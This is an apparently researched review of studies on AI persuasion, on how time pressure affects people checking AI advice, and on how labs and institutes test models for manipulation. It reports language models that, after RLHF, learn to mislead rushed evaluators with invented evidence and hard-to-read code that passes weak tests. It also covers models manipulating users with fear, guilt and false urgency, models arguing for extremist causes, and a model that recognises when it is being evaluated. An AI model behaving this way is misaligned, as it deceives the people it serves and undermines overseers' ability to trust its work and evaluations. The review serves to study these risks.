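All three readers move by 9 points on average, so an experiment that mixed strong and weak messages would show no effect of distraction on persuasion. With only strong messages, distraction would appear to protect people. The gap between the effects of strong and weak messages is the useful measure, much as sensitivity (d′) is for judging truth. Real readers may also rely more on tone and length when they can't think, which would raise the average too, like a shift in response bias.

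### Happy readers in a hurry

In a 1989 study, Diane Mackie and Leila Worth varied both mood and reading time. They put some people in a good mood and left others in a neutral one, then gave them strong or weak arguments for a view they disagreed with. Some had limited time to read, and others could take as long as they liked.

With limited time, readers in a neutral mood still found strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones, but happy readers were persuaded about equally by both. Without a time limit, happy readers spent longer on the message than neutral readers did and could tell strong arguments from weak ones. Mackie and Worth concluded that a good mood takes up some of the mental capacity people need to evaluate an argument, perhaps by bringing other pleasant thoughts to mind.

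Herbert Bless, whose account of mood Forgas prefers, published related experiments with colleagues in 1990. Sad students changed their minds only when the arguments were strong, while happy students were equally persuaded by strong and weak ones. The happy students noticed the difference when the researchers told them to pay attention to the arguments. This suggests they could evaluate the message but hadn't bothered to, which differs from Mackie and Worth's explanation.

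In a second experiment, Bless and colleagues gave some students another task to do while the message played. Sad students given this task no longer found strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones. The task made little difference to happy students, presumably because they hadn't been examining the arguments anyway. This supports the earlier prediction that haste would make sad readers somewhat worse at telling weak arguments from strong ones, though the experiment used a second task rather than a deadline.

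Both sets of experiments used groups of students that were small by today's standards, and they would be worth repeating with larger ones. They also fit the research on fake news less neatly than they seem to, because in them a strong argument is one that readers find convincing when they think about it, whether or not it is true. A chatbot that invents a precise statistic may have produced a strong argument in this sense, since readers usually can't see anything wrong with it.

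Oddly, the model then predicts that a hurried reader will be less persuaded by a well-argued falsehood than a careful reader who can't check it. Danry and colleagues' results on logically valid explanations fit this prediction. Haste should do the most harm when an argument has a flaw that a careful reader would notice.

None of the AI persuasion experiments described so far gave readers a deadline or changed their mood. The 2026 study with the slowed-down AI comes closest, but it changed the speed and length of the messages, and participants could still spend as long as they liked reading each one within the four-minute limit. It is therefore uncertain whether a chatbot would persuade a busy person more easily than a relaxed one. A busy person might even be harder to persuade if the chatbot's arguments are good, or only look good.

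### When people don't bother to argue

People with plenty of time may still fail to think of objections if they see no point in arguing. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others believed they were talking to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued for the opposite view.

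Participants who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, using "but" and "however" less often and giving fewer reasons for their own view. They were also more persuaded. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI has no real opinions or has fixed ones, so arguing with it is a waste of effort. Arguing helps people resist persuasion because it makes them come up with reasons for what they already think.

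Three further results support this explanation. Participants argued more when told that the AI could be persuaded, and the AI lost some of its advantage. The same happened when participants had the goal of persuading their partner. When participants couldn't answer a message, labeling it as coming from an AI rather than a human no longer made it more persuasive. Tomaino's essays don't include the sizes of these effects. People may also defend their political views more readily than their exercise habits.

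People may also argue less with an AI because they trust it more, whether or not they think it can change its mind. According to Stanford University (2025), Zakary Tormala and a colleague, Lu, found that people were more receptive to opposing messages when they believed an AI had written them. These people thought an AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. The effect appeared with messages rather than conversations, and Tomaino's explanation predicts no advantage for AI in messages. However, being receptive to a message is not quite the same as being persuaded by it.

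Other studies don't find that people are easier to persuade when they think they are talking to an AI. In an experiment described in Goel's *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (2025), people didn't change their beliefs more when they thought their partner was ChatGPT, but they did when they thought it was a human expert. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers research in which the partner's supposed identity didn't affect how much people's beliefs changed. Those who thought they were talking to an AI wrote in slightly simpler and less varied language. That could mean they put less effort into the discussion, as Tomaino would expect, but they weren't easier to persuade.

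In an earlier debate experiment with GPT-4, about three-quarters of those who faced the AI identified it correctly. People who believed that their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. According to the American magazine Reason, the researchers suggested that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less than losing to a person. But the researchers did not randomly assign these beliefs, so some participants may have decided that their opponent was an AI *because* its arguments were so good.

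People can dismiss an AI that disagrees with them. In a University of Michigan experiment that Gadget reported in *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, 482 American adults made a choice in an imaginary dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. An AI then agreed or disagreed with their reasoning. Agreement made them more confident, but disagreement did not significantly reduce their confidence. Participants it disagreed with also saw the AI as more machine-like and less able to understand emotions. Each participant received only one reply, on a question with no correct answer, so the AI had little chance to persuade them with facts.

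Tomaino's explanation might partly account for why the slowed-down AI was less persuasive than the fast one. Participants rated the slower version about 7.5 points more human-like. If some of them thought they were talking to a person, they may have argued back more and been harder to persuade, regardless of how many claims the AI made.

Distraction and a belief that arguing is pointless may have the same effect, because both lead people to think of fewer objections. If someone has already stopped looking for objections, a deadline will weaken their resistance less. Haste might therefore matter more when people think they are arguing with a person than when they think they are arguing with an AI. An experiment could test this by varying both the deadline and whether participants believe their partner is a person or an AI.

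## Can people who check an AI's work against the clock tell when it misleads them?

Developers use people's judgements to train and evaluate AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve answers that are wrong but convincing, this training rewards the language model for being convincing.

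People who rate AI output often work fast. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies evaluate, train and advertise models using feedback from anonymous users, who may spend only a minute on each judgement. Raters may also know less than the model. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of judges who can't tell from reading a program whether it will run. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) adds that ordinary biases, such as sticking too closely to the first number one sees, distort the feedback.

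A hurried checker may simply accept the AI's verdict. Following an AI's wrong advice is called overreliance. People can avoid it completely by ignoring the AI, but then they also lose its good advice.

### Taking good advice and rejecting bad advice

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 Americans to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. After giving an answer, participants saw an AI's verdict and could change their minds. The researchers chose the 24 reviews so that half were genuine and the AI was wrong about half of them. Each participant judged eight reviews on each of these terms:

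- a bonus of 50 cents for every correct answer
- the same bonus, but with 80 cents deducted for every wrong answer
- a bonus of 50 cents for every correct answer given within 30 seconds

A third of the participants saw only the AI's verdict. Another third also saw the review with the words that had influenced the AI highlighted, and the rest saw an explanation by ChatGPT. The researchers had told ChatGPT which verdict to justify, so its explanations supported wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

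The study used two measures of how people handled the advice:

taking good advice = wrong answers corrected after good advice ÷ all wrong answers followed by good advice

rejecting bad advice = right answers kept despite bad advice ÷ all right answers followed by bad advice

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% for taking good advice and 0% for rejecting bad advice, while someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad does well on both, so the two measures together separate this skill from a general willingness to follow the AI, much as d′ and c do for judgements of truth.

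Compared with the plain bonus, the penalty and the timed bonus had these effects:

| Explanation shown | Pressure | Taking good advice | Rejecting bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Penalty | Little change | Down 6% |
| None | Timed bonus | Little change | Down |
| Highlighted words | Penalty | Up | Little change |
| Highlighted words | Timed bonus | Down | Down |
| ChatGPT's reasons | Penalty | Down 5% | Down 8% |
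| ChatGPT's reasons | Timed bonus | Down | Down |

Among people who saw ChatGPT's reasons, both drops under the timed bonus and the drop in rejecting bad advice under the penalty were statistically significant. None of the other changes were significant.

The drop in both measures means that people became worse at choosing which advice to follow. If everyone had relied on the AI more, they would have taken more good advice as well as more bad. Haduong and Smith think that anxious participants did rely on it more when they were timed, and one participant wrote that they "just went with it".

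The deadline was generous, but people still rushed. They took about 30 seconds per review without it and 20 seconds with it, leaving a third of the allowed time unused. The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. This would be expected if the reviews contained few clues that people could use, and earlier readers had been right only 55% of the time.

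These results are rough because each person saw only four reviews with bad advice under each kind of pressure, and started with the right answer on about two of them. The paper's accuracy figures are also unreliable. Its table shows final accuracy falling from 55% to 52% under the timed bonus, but gives the same numbers for all three explanation groups, even though the text reports that ChatGPT's reasons made people more accurate.

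### Seeing the AI's answer before forming your own

Participants in the hotel study always gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested whether that order matters. Their participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. This is a much fairer test of checking than the hotel reviews were, because everything needed to check the AI's recommendation was on the screen.

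The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the main experiment, 316 people worked on the puzzles for 20 minutes, some with two timers on the screen. One timer counted down the session, and the other showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

| AI's advice | Timers | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
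| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Before the person's answer | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Before the person's answer | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| After the person's answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| After the person's answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

An inferior medicine earned half a point. Overreliance here is how often people gave the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or inferior, so some of it comes from people settling for an acceptable medicine.

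The timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points when people saw the advice first. When people had to answer before seeing it, overreliance rose by 8 points, which could be chance. Answering first therefore seems to protect people in a hurry, though it adds about 14 seconds per puzzle.

Hurried people scored about the same whichever way they got the advice, and far better than hurried people who got none. Following a mostly reliable adviser more often means accepting more of its good answers as well as more of its mistakes. A doctor in an emergency room might accept that tradeoff, but it is a bad one for a developer who pays people to find the AI's mistakes, because raters who miss more than half of them add little to what the AI already says.

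An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timers on and off every five minutes. When the advice was shown first, overreliance rose only from 51% without timers to 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But people kept working faster after the timers were turned off, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The researchers therefore used separate groups in the main experiment.

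People who relied too much on the AI's advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles done under time pressure, these people scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify them in advance, so a developer would have to watch how raters behave to find them.

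Swaroop and colleagues attribute the effect of haste to anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and stop adjusting too early when time is short. Anchoring would also explain a result they cite from Cao and colleagues, who always showed the AI's advice after people had given their own answer. In that study, people usually followed the AI less when they had less time to reconsider. If anchoring is the reason, haste makes people favour whichever answer came first, whether it was the AI's or their own.

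### Pathologists with ten seconds

Experts also rely on AI advice under time pressure. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In each round, they had a ten-second timer for half of the images, and the picture blurred after three-quarters of the time.

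The researchers measured reliance by how far the final estimate had moved towards the AI's:

reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − own| + |final − AI's|)

A pathologist who estimated 40% alone, saw the AI's estimate of 60% and settled on 55% would have a reliance of 0.75, having moved 15 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate. Average reliance was 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it, a small but statistically significant rise.

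This doesn't show that haste increased overreliance, because the measure includes reliance on good advice as well as bad. It also counts any change between the two rounds as reliance. Estimates made two weeks apart would differ somewhat even if the pathologist ignored the AI. If haste makes estimates more erratic, that alone would make reliance appear to rise.

In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists were also especially inclined to accept wrong advice when it resembled their own earlier mistake. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen this tendency, but it seemed to weaken slightly, perhaps because hurried pathologists accepted advice whether or not it agreed with them. The researchers did not test the difference between the two conditions statistically, so it may be due to chance.

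### When training rewards approval

The AI advisers in these experiments made ordinary mistakes, and no one had trained them to win their users' approval. Wen and colleagues instead kept the time limit fixed and compared language models before and after RLHF.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,750 words). Reading one at 240 words a minute would take about 16 minutes, so the evaluators could only search for the relevant parts. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

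The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which was close to how the students checked programs.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' errors, before → after RLHF | Wrong work approved, before → after RLHF |
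|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points. An error rate of 58.5% is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The evaluators spent at least as much time checking after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540). But the work they were checking had changed. The question-answering model had always made up evidence, but after training its inventions were more convincing and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the students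 had to depend on their tests, and the faulty programs often passed all of them.

Every evaluator had a deadline, so the experiment can't show how much of this was due to time pressure. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answers when the question set was made, which hints that the deadline mattered, but those people hadn't read an AI's argument for the wrong answer.

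### Was the training realistic?

*Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, argues that faults in the training produced much of the effect. During training, the question-answering model was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases left out the information it needed. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good.

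Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1 in place of Llama 2) and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So both the missing text and the model affected the results.

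Wen and colleagues reply in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they hid the story from the reward model on purpose. They argue that people with limited time can't check long articles either, so hiding the text imitates realistic supervision. This fairly describes some raters, but even a rushed rater can usually look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The original paper also didn't mention the choice and presented its training as standard practice.

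The critics are more convincing about how models come to mislead people. Their rerun has less bearing on whether people can tell, because they didn't repeat the human evaluation. In the original evaluation, people who had the passage in front of them approved about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. The programming result also has fewer flaws. The training cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

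*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate evidence linking approval to misleading language. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. Satisfaction ratings don't show whether the answers led anyone to believe something false.

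### More time for each judgement, or more judgements?

One remedy is to give raters more time, though on a fixed budget, more time per judgement means fewer judgements to train on. AISI lists as an open question whether more time to reflect helps or hurts overall, given the lost training data.

At the speeds Swaroop and colleagues recorded, hurried people who saw the AI's advice first would score more points in an hour than unhurried people, but would also lose more to mistakes. An unhurried person would finish about 47 puzzles, score 36 points and lose about 11 to mistakes. A hurried person would finish about 88, score 65 and lose about 23.

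Whether the extra correct answers outweigh the extra mistakes depends on what kind of mistakes they are. Suppose a developer can pay for 600 minutes of rating, and that raters decide whether an answer is right or wrong. Given three minutes they are correct 80% of the time, and given one minute, 70%. If their mistakes are random, a rough measure of how much n judgements with accuracy p can teach a model is:

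value = n(2p − 1)²

At 50% accuracy the value is zero, since coin tosses teach nothing however many there are. The developer could spend the time in three ways:

| Plan | Answers judged | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes each | 200 | 160 | 40 | 72 |
| One minute each | 600 | 420 | 180 | 96 |
| One minute each from three raters, majority decides | 200 | 157 | 43 | 65 |

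Quick judgements of many different answers are worth a third more here than slow ones, even though they contain over four times as many mistakes. This advantage disappears if the accuracy of one-minute judgements falls below about 67%, and at 60% the quick judgements would be worth 24.

The calculation doesn't hold when the mistakes aren't random. If an invented quotation fools one rater, it will probably fool the next, and a model trained on their verdicts will learn to invent quotations. In Wen and colleagues' worst case, evaluators were right 41.5% of the time. Even if their mistakes were independent and all the questions equally hard, a majority of three such evaluators would be right 37% of the time. Adding more judgements of that quality would lower accuracy further, while slower judgements would be worth paying for if the extra minutes brought accuracy above 50%. We can't tell from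 Wen and colleagues' experiment whether they would, because it used only one time limit for each task.

A developer could also let raters decide how to divide their time among items. AISI notes that the best policy is to decide quickly on both very easy and very hard items, because extra thought changes little, and asks whether people do this when judging AI outputs. Under this policy, raters would judge a persuasive wrong answer too quickly because it looks like an easy item.

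AISI also suggests giving more weight to judgements that raters feel sure about. That would help only if raters' confidence falls when their accuracy does. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators were more often completely confident in wrong answers to the reading questions after the model had been trained with RLHF, although the payment scheme discouraged them from admitting doubt. The pathologists' confidence barely changed under the ten-second timer, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5, even though they appeared to rely more on the AI.

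## How do developers and public institutes measure an AI's power to persuade?

Developers and public institutes measure an AI's power to persuade by giving it fixed sets of questions, having it talk to simulated users, or running experiments with people. They use these tests because a rater's approval of an answer doesn't show whether the answer would change anyone's mind. Only the experiments with people measure persuasion directly, but they take longer, and ethical rules limit what researchers can try.

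### Fixed questions and simulated users

A benchmark gives every model the same set of prompts and scores the responses. Akbulut and colleagues describe several. DarkBench checks for manipulative design patterns, such as flattering users or trying to keep them talking. PersuSafety tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks.

The research organisation FAR.AI built a similar test of willingness, the Attempt to Persuade Eval. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that many leading models argued for conspiracy theories and terrorism when researchers simply asked them to. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote empathic and coercive arguments for joining ISIS. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried to persuade almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on plainly harmful ones. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to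 Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a later round of testing, reports that GPT and Claude had improved and Gemini had worsened.

Researchers can repeat such a test on each new model to track willingness to persuade, but it doesn't measure whether the arguments work. A model that agrees to every request could argue less persuasively than one that refuses most of them.

In a simulation, a second language model plays the person. This allows long conversations, and on subjects that would be unethical to try on real people. Akbulut and colleagues gave their simulated users either low or high knowledge of a policy issue and either low or high resistance to the AI. They also had real people discuss policy with the model, so it is possible to compare the two. The figures are the share of the model's replies that contained at least one manipulative tactic:

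| Model's instructions | Simulated users | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal and a list of tactics | 64.5% | 30.3% |
| Hidden goal only | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| Help the user decide | 1.9% | – |

The simulation ranked the first two versions correctly but more than doubled both rates. The researchers think this is because simulated users behave differently from real ones. The instructions may also have differed, since the researchers could push the model harder when no real person would read the result. Simulated users therefore seem useful for comparing models, but a poor guide to how often a model will manipulate people.

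They are an even worse guide to whether manipulation succeeds. The researchers told some of these users that they had "a tendency to accept" the AI's advice, so their agreement would mostly reflect that instruction.

### Nine experiments at Google DeepMind

For their main test, published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working websites. They ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

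Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, one more powerful and one with fewer risks.

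About a third of participants then read cards that made a one-sided case. The rest chatted for at least five turns with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. One version of the model was also told to use manipulative tactics. The other was told to pursue the goal without inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone.

After giving their position again, participants had two chances to act on it. The first was free, and let them sign a petition about the policy or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. The second involved money. In the policy experiments, participants could donate some of their bonus (up to $3 in the US) to a campaign group. In finance, they could invest an extra $1, which might double or halve. In health, they could give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement.

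The researchers had made up the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and they never invested any participant's money. But participants didn't learn this until the end, so their choices still show what they were willing to do.

The study counted two kinds of belief change. Participants who started on the opposite side from the model "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of 50. Those who started on the model's side, or at exactly 50, "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Moving from 48 to 52 counts as a flip, but the much larger move from 5 to 45 doesn't, so the results are hard to compare with the average shifts in points that Hackenburg and colleagues reported.

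### How far people moved

The study's counts give these shares of participants:

| Outcome | Subject | Cards | AI, goal only | AI, goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Flipped belief | Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Signed petition or asked for adviser | Policy | 34% | 39% | 40% |
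| | Finance | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| | Health | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Committed money | Policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| | Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Both versions of the AI changed significantly more beliefs about policy and finance than the cards did. Their effect on behaviour was smaller. People who talked to the AI were more likely to sign a petition and to invest their bonus, but the differences in donations and in requests for a financial adviser could be due to chance.

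Asking for an adviser is also an odd measure of successful manipulation. The adviser was offered to help participants carry out their chosen plan, but a good adviser might talk a client out of a bad investment. Someone who asks for one may be less sure of the AI's advice than someone who doesn't.

In health, the AI hardly outperformed the cards. The version with tactics flipped more beliefs than the cards did, but the version with only a goal strengthened fewer, and neither had a detectable effect on behaviour. Participants also found the health chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training on medical topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

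The researchers conclude that manipulation was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but this ranking depends partly on the cards used for comparison. The finance cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of participants, while the health cards did so for 58%. With tactics, the AI strengthened more beliefs in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The researchers acknowledge that the health cards, which quoted reviews from an invented focus group, may have been more appealing than the financial analysts' opinions. For flipped beliefs, finance ranks first with or without the comparison to the cards.

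The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which can make effects sound larger than they are. Its largest is 4.76, for strengthened beliefs in finance. The share of people who strengthened their beliefs there rose from 17% to 49%, which is a little under three times as many, not 4.76 times.

### Differences between countries

Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign up for something or commit money. American participants were more likely than British ones to strengthen their beliefs about policy and to donate. Otherwise the two countries were fairly similar, with no significant difference in seven of 12 comparisons. (The paper's text says nine of 14, but its table contains only 12.)

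These comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they show that Indian participants were more willing to act on their stated views, but not that AI manipulates Indians more easily. The policies, the funds and the value of the bonuses also differed between countries. Developers still have good reason not to assume that a British result applies in India, though comparing the AI's advantage over the cards in each country would be more informative.

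### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

To count manipulative tactics, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model label each of Gemini's replies in the policy experiments. It looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- turning people against another group
- casting doubt on other sources of information
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
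- pressure to conform
- false urgency

Gemini used at least one of these in 30.3% of replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a goal. Yet it flipped 49% and 46% of opposing beliefs, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

One likely reason is that most of the persuasion came from something other than appeals to fear. Both versions could answer questions and respond to objections, which the cards could not do. If that ability accounts for most of the AI's lead over the cards, a few more appeals to fear would add little.

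The tactics may also have had opposite effects. Conversations that appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs or behaviour, while those that turned people against a group or cast doubt on other sources were more likely to change beliefs. Fear, guilt and hostility to a group were the three most common tactics, so a simple count of tactics combines some that may make a conversation less persuasive with some that may make it more persuasive.

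These are only correlations, and the model chose its tactics during the conversation. It might have tried fear because a participant kept disagreeing, in which case fear would correlate with failure without causing it. The researchers also didn't adjust these results for the number of correlations they tested, and they corrected an earlier version after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

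The counts are rough. The labelling model agreed with outside experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the model had flagged as manipulative. When experts labelled a few of the hard cases, their agreement with the model was 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and their agreement with ordinary raters was slightly below 0. Such errors make a real link between tactics and success harder to detect.

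Counting replies also exaggerates the contrast between the two versions. If tactics were spread evenly, about 84% of five-reply conversations with the manipulative version would contain at least one tactic, compared with 37% for the "goal only" version. Many people in the "goal only" group probably faced some manipulation too.

Manipulation may still make a chatbot more persuasive, despite this result. With about 500 people in each group, the three-point gap in flipped beliefs has a margin of error of about six points either way. The manipulative version also did clearly better on health, flipping 55% of opposing beliefs compared with 41% for the other version. The researchers didn't count tactics in the health conversations because they had checked the labelling model only on policy. Manipulation may matter more when a chatbot's ordinary arguments are weak.

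Developers still need to test models on people, because the number of tactics a model uses in simulated conversations does not reliably predict how many people it will sway.

### The UK's persuasion experiments

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies mainly on experiments with people. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* names three concerns: open attempts to persuade, deceive or manipulate; one-sided emotional attachments to chatbots; and influence too subtle for people to notice.

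The large 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, which AISI describes as a study of the "levers" of persuasion, is part of this work. It varied the model, its instructions and the amount of personal tailoring, so it is better for finding out *why* a model is persuasive than DeepMind's design, which changed only whether the model was told to manipulate.

DeepMind's test is stricter because it compares the AI with persuasive cards rather than with no persuasion, but its results also depend on how good the cards are.

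AISI has designed a game that more closely resembles the experiments on lie detection. One player, the detective, chats with a second player and tries to work out that player's gender. The researchers tell the second player either to be honest or to deceive. An AI can be the second player, to test whether people can tell when it is lying, or the detective, to test how well it reads people.

Each round has a right answer, so researchers could separate the detective's sensitivity (d′) from general suspicion. But the detective knows from the start that the other player may be lying, as in most lie-detection experiments. AISI also intended the lie, about gender in a game, to be harmless, and people may be less careful about it than about a lie that could cost them money.

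AISI plans to study models that use more than text and people's longer relationships with chatbots. It also wants to find out whether people who take an AI's advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off, which researchers can't learn from measuring changes in opinion.

### What developers and regulators do with the results

Google tests for manipulation under its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its level for harmful manipulation as exploratory. The level covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour through conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (November 2025) explains that the framework deals with harmful outcomes rather than manipulative tactics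 as such, and that the level and how it is assessed may change.

Manipulation still has its own chapter in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). About 11 pages cover whether the model reaches the critical level, and other sections cover outside testing and bringing out the model's full abilities. In a summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it can't rule out that the model is approaching its thresholds for cyberattacks, biological information and evading oversight. The summary doesn't list manipulation, but it alone doesn't show how close Google thinks the model came to that threshold.

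Google has also introduced lower "tracked" levels for some risks. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, mentions them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for misalignment, where an AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The Argon report assesses tracked levels for weapons and loss of control but lists none for manipulation, so Google seems to have no lower level that would give an early warning about a model's power to manipulate.

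In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Google's framework. Akbulut and colleagues list OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, among the documents that still refer to manipulation or related ideas. A rule about behaviour can forbid a model to manipulate people, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how persuasive the model would be if it did.

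In April 2024, Anthropic published its own experiment, in which Claude 3 Opus wrote arguments on emerging policy issues that were about as persuasive as human ones, as Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) report in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*. The experiment tested written arguments rather than conversations, and the model is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how persuasive Anthropic's current models could be in a long chat.

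European law also focuses on outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results.

Researchers testing a model before release can't ethically cause significant harm to find out whether the model is capable of it, so they measure its effect on small, harmless choices instead. Nobody has shown what share of beliefs a model would have to change in a made-up investment task to indicate a risk of severe harm.

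Small effects could still matter for a widely used chatbot. In the policy experiments, about 40% of people who talked to the manipulative version signed a petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. The same gap across a million users would mean more than 60,000 extra signatures, but this estimate rests on the large assumption that ordinary users would respond like paid participants.

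### How realistic are the tests?

Participants in the DeepMind experiments had to exchange at least five messages with the model. They also couldn't leave the browser window, because the researchers didn't want them to discover that the campaign groups were fictitious. The test therefore gave the AI an attentive audience that couldn't check its claims, whereas an ordinary user can close the chat, search for the group or ask a friend.

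Getting people's attention outside an experiment is expensive. Chen and colleagues, cited by Noels and colleagues, estimate that chatbots persuade about as many voters per person reached as video advertisements do, but are hard to use on a large scale because people have to be paid to talk to them.

The choice of topic may matter too. The researchers assigned policies at random, and people are probably easier to persuade on an issue they have barely thought about. In the health experiments, participants chose a problem that concerned them, such as poor sleep. The researchers told participants in the finance and health experiments that they were trying out a new AI platform, which may have made them more cooperative than customers would be.

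Other features of the experiments may lead them to understate the risk. A real manipulator could lie freely, draw on personal information and come back every day. The DeepMind experiments ended with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood what had been false. This correction protects participants, but a later survey would measure its effects along with those of the manipulation.

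A model might also use fewer manipulative tactics when it recognises a test than it would with a customer, particularly if its instructions contain only a goal. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon is much more likely than earlier models to recognise that it is being evaluated, and it is unclear how much this affects the results.

None of the evaluations described here randomly assigns some people a deadline or measures mood. The DeepMind study covers haste only through false urgency, which was one of the eight tactics its labelling model was used to detect and wasn't among the three most common. AISI's published plans don't mention deadlines or mood.

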